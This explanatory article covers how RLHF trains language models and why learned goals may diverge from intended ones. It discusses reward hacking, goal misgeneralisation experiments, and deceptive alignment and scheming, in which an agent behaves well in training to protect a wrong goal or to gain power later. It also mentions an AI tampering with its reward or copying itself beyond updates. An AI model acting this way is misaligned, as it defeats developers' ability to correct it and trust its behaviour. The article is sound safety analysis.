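# Inductive biases in RLHF and the risk that learned objectives diverge from intended ones

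## How RLHF trains a model, and the objectives it involves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for a good output, such as explaining a concept clearly or answering politely. People compare responses, a neural network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to produce responses that the network scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to instruction following in early 2022 and to ChatGPT later that year, and developers have used some form of it for most large chatbots since then.

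RLHF trains a model to earn a high score, which is a proxy for what the developers want. How closely the trained model matches their intention depends on the data and on the inductive biases of the learning methods.

### From text predictor to policy

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of mostly web text. Nothing in that objective concerns answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a purely pretrained model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar facts, producing text that resembles a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on top of the same network, answers in two sentences and stops.

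Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the first part of that difference. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the network trains on those answers with the same next-token loss as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs, and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The result is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

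*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. This provides everything reinforcement learning needs except a reward. An explanation of opportunity cost has no winner, as a game of Go does, so developers have to build a reward from data.

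Developers train the reward model on comparisons, which people can often supply more easily than expert demonstrations. The base policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a rater ranks them. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

### The reward model

The reward model is itself a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one. Engineers add a single linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

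P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. When two responses have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance.

Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

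The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point below. The predicted choices and the loss depend only on this gap, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes neither. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Training the policy

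In the last stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each finished response, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The basic step in the common algorithms is to move the weights in the direction that makes each token in a response more probable, in proportion to the response's advantage, which is how far it scored above what the policy usually gets on that prompt. If the advantage is negative, the tokens become less probable.

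Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in the original recipe, uses another large network to estimate the reward the policy usually gets. It also limits each update: once a well-rewarded token has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the policy generated the response, making it even more likely no longer improves the training objective. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

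In best-of-N selection, the base policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. The policy's weights don't change. With N = 16, the chosen response is on average at about the 94th percentile of the base policy's responses to that prompt, as ranked by the reward model. Researchers like best-of-N as a comparison because it applies the same learned reward without reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that PPO typically moves the policy much further from its starting point.

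That distance matters because the reward model learned mostly from text that the base policy wrote. The further the trained policy moves away, the less its responses resemble anything in the comparison data, and the less reason there is to trust the scores. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response from the policy π, and π₀ the base policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that π writes, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when π often writes things that π₀ would hardly ever write. The coefficient β sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a further reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy's responses varied, where otherwise they might collapse onto a single high-reward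 answer.

This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by β and collecting the logarithms turns it into a single KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is that distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. The better answer's probability rises to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and over 99.9% at β = 0.1.

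The optimal policy therefore always depends on the base policy. If the base policy makes one response a million times less likely than another, that response needs a reward nearly 14β higher to become equally likely. The formula describes the optimum, but a real training run stops short of it. Computing Z exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so PPO approaches the solution by trial and error, subtracting β · log(π / π₀) from each response's score. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy and trained the policy directly on the comparisons, which makes the policy's probabilities an implicit reward model.

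### Four objectives that are easy to confuse

"What the model was trained to do" can mean at least four things. The intended objective is what the developers want, represented in formulas as the true reward. The raters' judgements are choices that particular people made under particular instructions, with limited time. The learned reward is the scoring function that the reward model computes after training. The policy's goal is whatever the trained policy pursues, if it pursues anything.

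Suppose developers want accurate summaries of medical papers. Raters who cannot check every figure choose the summary that reads better. Longer summaries happen to win slightly more often, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores. Training on those scores produces a policy that writes long, fluent summaries. The policy may write at length out of habit, without any aim, or it may aim to please readers or to score well, and its behaviour in training may be the same in all three cases.

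The usual notation obscures the difference between the intended objective and the reward behind the raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues, following common practice, assume that comparisons come from a latent reward that nobody can access. Because this reward reflects the raters' choices, it matches the intended objective only if the raters judge as the developers would want them to. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters cannot reveal whether they do.

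Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which shows only that training moved the model towards what labellers like. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not peculiar to the original group, though a second group of raters can easily share the first group's blind spots. Tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text give better evidence about the intended objective. On those tasks, the share of answers containing made-up information fell from 41% to 21%.

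Several established names refer to gaps between these objectives.

| Name | Where the gap lies | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Outer misalignment | Between the intended objective and the learned reward | The score ranks a worse response above a better one |
| Reward hacking | The same gap, once a policy exploits it | A high score by a route the developers did not intend |
| Inner misalignment | Between the learned reward and the policy's goal | The policy pursues something that went along with reward in training but is not what the reward measures |
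| Goal misgeneralisation | Between the intended objective and the policy's goal, in new situations | Competent behaviour towards the wrong end |

Writers define outer misalignment, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation differently, and the definitions overlap. Outer misalignment is a fault in the reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits such a fault. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward was right on every training example, because two goals can favour the same behaviour on all of those examples and different behaviour on new inputs.

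The names also differ in how much they assume about the model. Inner misalignment makes sense only if the policy has something worth calling a goal, while reward hacking can happen without one. For example, best-of-N selection only ranks the base policy's responses, but it can pick one that the reward model wrongly scores highly. With a large enough N, it can also cause overoptimisation, in which raising the learned reward lowers the true reward. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to scale updates to the weights, which does not in itself give the network a goal. Whether the network learns to represent the reward, or to aim at it, is an empirical question.

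### Inductive bias, and where it enters

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, if the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 2, 4 and 6, linear regression fits them perfectly. So does a fully grown decision tree, a model that splits the inputs into ranges and predicts one value for each. But for the input 10, the regression predicts 20 while the tree predicts 6, the value for its last range, because the two methods have different inductive biases.

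General arguments about unintended goals depend heavily on this point. If many goals fit the same training record, the record alone does not determine which one a model learns, so something about the training method must. In RLHF, the method influences which goal is learned in at least five places.

Pretraining probably has the most influence on which solutions RLHF favors, since the reward model and the policy both start from a network that already represents a great deal about language and the world. Later training changes that network more gently. Lambert puts the usual learning rate for supervised fine-tuning at one to two orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. Solutions that reuse what is already in the network are therefore easier to reach than solutions that need something new. The reward model's architecture also favors reuse. Its score is a linear function of the network's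 final internal state, so a quality that the state already encodes in a simple way is easy to reward.

The loss functions also introduce biases. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the score gap between responses that the reward model already ranks correctly. Engineers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. In policy training, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each prompt counts. If the grader gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, a single correct response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9. If eight of the 16 are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of 1. Rare successes therefore affect the weights much more, which Lambert treats as a trade-off, since prompts with few successes can be the hardest and most instructive.

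Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it samples text from the policy itself. It can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces at least occasionally, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text that someone else wrote, even if the model assigns that text a very low probability. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which the two methods trained a model to navigate city streets with absolute directions, such as north and east, and the test used relative directions, left and right. Accuracy per step on that test started at 80.8%. It rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment shows that the choice of method can determine what a model learns from a task, but it does not isolate sampling as the cause, because the methods also differ in other ways.

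The KL penalty is the one bias that designers add on purpose and can write down exactly. Among policies with the same average reward, the objective favours the one closest to the base policy, and β sets how strongly.

### RLHF beside newer methods in 2026

RLHF is now one of several stages of training that follow pretraining. Lambert divides these into instruction tuning, preference tuning (RLHF and its relatives) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In RLVR, a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. For example, when the policy is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. RLVR uses largely the same algorithms as RLHF, especially GRPO. Tülu 3 introduced the name in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the approach famous a few months later.

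Some graders fall between a human rater and a program. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, often following written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. More data will average out noise but reproduce bias. Human raters have systematic leanings too, so their bias is low only by comparison. Rubric graders go a step further and give a language model a checklist for each prompt. For a request for five mysterious museum artefacts, the checklist might require exactly five, each from a different culture, and a sense of intrigue. The first two items are close to verifiable, but the third is still a matter of taste.

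A single model usually goes through several of these training methods. The final stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models, and in some 2026 recipes, developers train multiple specialist models (more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and distil them into one. Odd behaviour in a released chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the effects of RLHF unless someone has trained versions with and without it.

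How widely a finding applies depends on which part of the pipeline it concerns. Results about the Bradley-Terry model apply wherever a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, whether made by people or AI systems, but have little bearing on rewards from a program that checks arithmetic. Findings about raters' tastes apply mainly to human feedback, though an AI judge trained on human preferences may well inherit those tastes. Results that rely on the closed-form solution require a KL penalty, which many developers of reasoning models have removed, partly to let the policy explore and partly because they consider verifiable rewards harder to exploit. Findings that follow from the policy learning on its own samples should apply most widely, since both RLHF and RLVR train the policy that way.

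RLVR also brings the score closer to the intended objective, but the two can still differ. Checking a final number leaves little room for error about that number, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. A set of tests covers only some of what a program should do, so code can pass every test and still be wrong.

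## The argument that training may produce an unintended goal

Even if the grader never made a mistake and the score always matched the intended objective, the policy could still learn to pursue a different goal, because more than one goal can fit the same training record. People who worry about this mostly argue from machine learning in general, and their best-known paper predates ChatGPT.

### Goals that nobody chose

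In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is for from what it aims at, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes until one worked, but the cap itself does no searching. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to work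 well in training.

Why would gradient descent build a network that searches, when a collection of good habits might do? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. Suppose the environment contains N situations, each needing its own policy, and training can apply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. A network able to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits to build, and training spreads the remainder over the N situations. Each situation then receives

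(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, while x always counts in full. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable simplifications. They also thought that no system at the time produced dangerous mesa-optimisers.

Their simplest example of what could go wrong is an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate just as skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

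*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a more alarming case, in which an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model, somewhat above human level, that understands its own situation and has gone through ordinary pretraining and RLHF on long real-world tasks. Carlsmith describes this number as a gut estimate.

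Both works rely on four premises, though neither numbers them this way:

1. Many different goals earn high reward in training.
2. Training does not single out the intended goal from among them.
3. In new situations, a policy's abilities carry over further than its goal does.
4. Later training does not correct the error.

Premise 1 needs little defence, since many things go along with success in any rich environment. Premise 2 is harder to defend. Sometimes nothing in the training data distinguishes two goals, as with the red doors. Hubinger and colleagues add that such information may not help even when it is present. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp. But an agent that aims at light and an agent that aims at button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so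 training, which compares only their behaviour, won't favour either one.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favor proxies, because a proxy is often easier to compute than the intended goal. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe with far less thought.

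Premise 3 is most plausible for a mesa-optimiser. A planner in an unfamiliar maze finds a new route because its search works on any maze, but nothing in the new maze corrects a wrong destination.

As for premise 4, further training on the same sort of inputs may provide no new information about which goal is right. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which the network behaves in a way that prevents training from correcting its goal. For example, developers might reward an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent might acquire the goal of reaching corner B. It will play five episodes, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. Behaving well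 is therefore the better strategy for an agent with the wrong goal if that goal extends beyond the next update, the agent knows roughly what training rewards, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

Carlsmith doubts that this would protect a goal very well, because gradient descent keeps changing the network no matter how well it behaves. He compares the situation to stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for your favourite charity, while a machine adjusts your neurons to make you a better stacker. Your choice of charity might well change along the way. Also, once a schemer is behaving perfectly for strategic reasons, many other long-term goals would lead to the same behaviour, so its goal could drift without affecting its score.

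### Coins and cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels, and gets a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles to the end of the level, and generally ignored the coin.

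The reward was correct on every training level. "Get the coin" and "go right" both earned the full reward, so premise 1 held by construction, and the agent acquired the goal that the researchers did not intend. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right, which got it in 55.50%.

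Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, and one of their experiments supports this. The critic, the network that PPO uses to estimate reward, gave its highest values to scenes at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through the wall in all 114 trials in which it reached it, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before it. The policy had learned to go right instead of stopping at the wall that the critic had learned to value. Both had trained on the same levels with the same reward, so the data alone cannot explain this difference.

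Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, and a designer could not have told from the reward which the agent would follow.

The error was easy to prevent, however. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that spreading the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Premise 2 is therefore secure in CoinRun only when the training data confound the two goals almost perfectly.

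The unintended goal was harder to eliminate in mazes with cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse with the cheese in or near the top-right corner, and it kept using location as a proxy until the region where cheese could appear was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using only three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it.

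Training produced two tendencies in the mouse's network, one to seek the cheese and one to go to the corner region, and the layout of the maze determined which prevailed. This result conflicts with the way people often describe reinforcement learning, as selecting the policies with the highest reward and leaving inductive bias to break any ties. On that description, the mouse should have become a reliable cheese-seeker, because going to the corner region does not in itself reach the cheese. The corner goal therefore earned less reward, and there was no tie to break.

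It would be easy to make too much of this. A mouse that heads for the corner until there is cheese nearby loses very little reward in training, so the policy as a whole may have been close to the best available. The result does more damage to the assumption that a trained network has one goal, drawn from a list of goals that each maximise reward. (Alexander Turner, one of the researchers, argues more generally that reward is not what trained policies optimise for.)

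Language models can also learn a proxy when the reward is correct. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The reward was correct on every question, but the model learned to choose answers by their position, and its behaviour also shifted on kinds of data it had never trained on.

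Premise 3 also has some support from games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), policies that failed at the intended goal on levels where it conflicted with a proxy were still capable enough to pursue the proxy, although it had never been a training reward. But none of these experiments demonstrates a mesa-optimiser, since behaviour such as running to the right requires no internal search. Langosco and colleagues also say that their own experiments don't demonstrate one.

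### Does the number of possible goals matter?

The experiments show that training can produce an unintended goal. Some writers argue that it probably will, by counting the goals that would lead a model to score well. In the version that Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to value the coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer, which scores well now in order to gain power later, can value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time, because any of these goals gives it a reason to seek that power. On this argument, far more possible schemers than non-schemers score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

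Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function on inputs it has never seen, while one that only fits its training examples can do anything on other inputs. There are vastly more networks of the second kind, so by that reasoning training should produce one of them.

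One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008. The share of those functions that get even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute, yet the trained network generalised. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent them does not explain this result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced such networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%.

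Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random within the circle gives 1/4. Similarly, the share of possible AI systems with acceptable goals depends on whether one counts goals, functions or settings of the weights.

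One reader of the post objected that acceptable goals will be a tiny share of possible goals on almost any reasonable way of counting. The reply was that very few of the DNA sequences that would build an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet a selection process can easily produce legs. This seems right to me, but it doesn't show how hard it is to build a selection process that produces acceptable goals.

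Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version either, and gives a calculation showing how it can fail. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run has many more. The number of options also matters less when the chooser prefers one type. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he will probably eat at a Mexican restaurant.

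The "hazy" counting argument remains. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it. Belrose and Pope reply that one could have made the same argument about overfitting and would have been wrong.

Carlsmith responds that giving overfitting substantial weight would have been reasonable before the evidence came in, and that the evidence about overfitting does not automatically apply to schemers. Similarly, we learn little about where Bob eats from the fact that he plays golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. To apply the evidence to schemers, one would have to name a property that they lack and that networks which generalise have. Consistency is not such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal during and after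 training.

The obvious candidate for the inductive bias is simplicity, which may not favour the intended goal. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are the same consideration. A short specification leaves many bits free to take any value, so simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights. Counting those settings would then predict that networks generalise, as they do, but not that they acquire the goal their developers intended.

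Simplicity may give a schemer only a small advantage. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes up about a millionth of the model. A capable schemer would need to understand honesty anyway, so it saves only the capacity needed to connect the concept to its motives. Carlsmith guesses that this saving is too small to make up for the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

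Belrose and Pope have shown that the number of functions or goals compatible with the training data does not predict which one gradient descent will find, but they have not shown that it finds the intended one. Their estimate for spontaneous scheming, perhaps 0.1% or less, also depends on claims about inductive bias. For example, they argue that networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith has shown that many goals would motivate good performance if scheming is a workable strategy, which makes scheming worth investigating but does not establish how likely it is.

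Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain goals in the sense the argument requires. They think a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people call the resulting pattern a "goal". The maze network partly supports this view, since its behaviour depended heavily on context. But Mini and colleagues also found eleven channels inside it that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing one of 32,768 activations, they could often send the mouse to a location they chose. A goal can evidently depend on context and still have a representation that researchers can find and edit.

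### Errors that cancel out or correct themselves

CoinRun had a correct reward, whereas RLHF trains on a learned reward that is only a proxy. Two errors could therefore cancel out if the reward favoured something bad and training failed to produce it. Byrnes accepts that this can happen but argues that nobody should assume it without a specific argument, and offers one candidate. Suppose an AI system could get the maximum reward by tampering with its own memory. Random exploration would almost never find the right sequence of actions. A system that understood the option might still avoid it because it would interfere with the system's existing goals, much as people avoid addictive drugs that they expect to enjoy. Training would then never reinforce the tampering.

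In RLHF, a policy that falls short of maximising the learned reward tends to stay near the base policy, because of the KL penalty and perhaps because policy-gradient methods favour nearby policies. Falling short is then an improvement whenever the base policy behaves better than the policy that would maximise the flawed reward. This weakens the usual objection that avoiding one bad outcome does not make a good one likely, just as a faulty navigation system may stop a rocket from reaching the Moon without making it likely to land on Mars.

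Byrnes also argues, against premise 4, that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in a system that keeps learning. If the system acts on a mistaken goal in a new situation, it gets a low reward and learns from it. The CoinRun results fit this, since the agent learned what the reward depended on when only a small share of levels had moved coins.

Byrnes allows for two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as editing the reward function or making copies that no longer receive updates. The second is a system deliberately avoiding the situations that would correct it. A deceptively aligned system does something similar when it hides its goal throughout training. Correction also depends on mistakes receiving lower reward. If raters cannot tell that an answer is wrong, a policy that aims to convince them does not get the low score that would correct it.

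The way developers usually build chatbots further weakens the self-correction argument. They train a model and then release it with fixed weights, so a mistake it makes after release doesn't change the model until they train it again. Even then, someone has to notice the mistake and include similar cases in the training.

### What would strengthen or weaken each premise for RLHF

The agents in these games learned from scratch, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained network. Pretraining could make the intended goal easier to learn, but it could do the same for unintended goals. The general argument cannot establish which effect is larger, because that depends on the inductive biases of pretraining, reward models and policy optimisation.

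| Premise | Stronger for RLHF if | Weaker for RLHF if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Many goals earn high reward | The base policy already contains many tendencies that raters would reward equally | Few such tendencies are within reach of the base policy |
| 2. Training does not single out the intended goal | Reward models and policies prefer easy cues, such as length or confidence, when these fit the comparisons as well as accuracy does | Pretraining makes accuracy or honesty as easy to learn from as the cues, so that a few comparisons can separate them |
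| 3. Abilities carry over further than the goal | Skills from pretraining work on almost any input, while the effects of RLHF fade away from its training prompts | The effects of RLHF spread as widely as the skills do |
| 4. Later training does not correct the error | Small updates and the KL penalty preserve early mistakes, or the policy learns to behave well only where it detects training | New comparisons reliably replace old tendencies, including in a policy that already scores well |

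## What preference data leave undetermined about the reward

Premise 2, that training does not single out the intended goal, can hold for the reward model before anyone trains a policy on its scores. Collecting more comparisons removes some of the uncertainty about the true reward, but no number of comparisons would remove the rest, because different rewards would lead to exactly the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

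*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of a reward can be identified from several kinds of data. It sorts possible reward functions into groups whose members would produce identical data. With enough data, a learning algorithm can find the right group, but its choice within that group depends only on its inductive bias. The choice matters if members of a group lead to different policies.

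### Shifts and gaps

One kind of ambiguity is harmless. Just as adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, neither does adding any function of the prompt alone, f(x), because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The new reward, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), also has the same optimal policy. Putting r′ into the closed-form solution gives

π₀(y|x) · exp(r′(x, y) / β) = exp(f(x) / β) · π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

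The extra factor exp(f(x) / β) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it also multiplies Z(x) and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results.

The shift matters only when someone compares scores for different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of raters who compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Their choices don't determine whether a poem that scores 7 is better than a program that scores 5. This ambiguity doesn't affect KL-penalised training, which only shifts probability among responses to the same prompt, but it matters if an engineer discards every response that scores below 5.

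The sizes of the reward gaps between responses matter more. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant c leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Developers can correct the overall scale by tuning β, but no value of β corrects the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give a refusal, a plain answer or a polished answer, and β is 0.25. The two rewards below rank the three responses identically.

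| Response | Reward 1 | Resulting policy | Reward 2 | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Plain answer | 1 | 40% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Polished answer | 1.1 | 59% | 1.1 | 97% |

A benchmark that checks only whether a reward model ranks pairs correctly would give both rewards the same mark.

Comparisons can reveal the size of the gap in reward between two answers if raters make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the polished answer to the plain one 52% of the time if reward 1 is correct and 73% of the time if reward 2 is, so repeated verdicts on that pair would show which is correct. Raters who never made mistakes would choose the polished answer every time under either reward, so their verdicts could not distinguish the two. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of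 behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur. Noiseless comparisons leave at least the reward's scale undetermined, and in some environments they reveal little beyond the order of preference.

A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which choice is best when outcomes are uncertain. For example, knowing that someone prefers A to B and B to C doesn't tell us whether they would choose B for certain over an even chance of A or C. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs a small environment in which a reward fits every noiseless preference but has a different optimal first move from the true reward.

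Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. In practice, raters usually judge a pair of responses once or a few times, so the reward model must infer the gap in reward between them from similar pairs. If raters always agree about some kind of pair, the size of the gap depends on when engineers stop training. The training method therefore helps determine the reward gaps that shape the policy.

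According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when raters choose one response only slightly more often than another, the two may be about equally good, or the raters may have lacked the information to tell them apart. A serious flaw that most raters overlook therefore looks like a small difference in quality. If all raters paid the same limited attention, this would only rescale the reward, but when attention varies, the choices may not fit any single scoring function.

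*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters how much they would pay for the better response. A $5 gap would then be worth five times as much as a $1 gap, which is not true of points on an ordinary rating scale. The proposal assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater.

### When the accurate answer is always the longer one

Suppose a reward model gives each response the score

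r = a · (accuracy) + b · (length),

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. In every comparison, raters see a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one, and they choose the correct answer 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means a gap of 2, so a + b = 2. Rewarding only accuracy (a = 2, b = 0) fits perfectly, and so does rewarding only length (a = 0, b = 2) or any other pair of weights that adds up to 2. A million more comparisons of the same sort would confirm the sum and reveal nothing about its parts.

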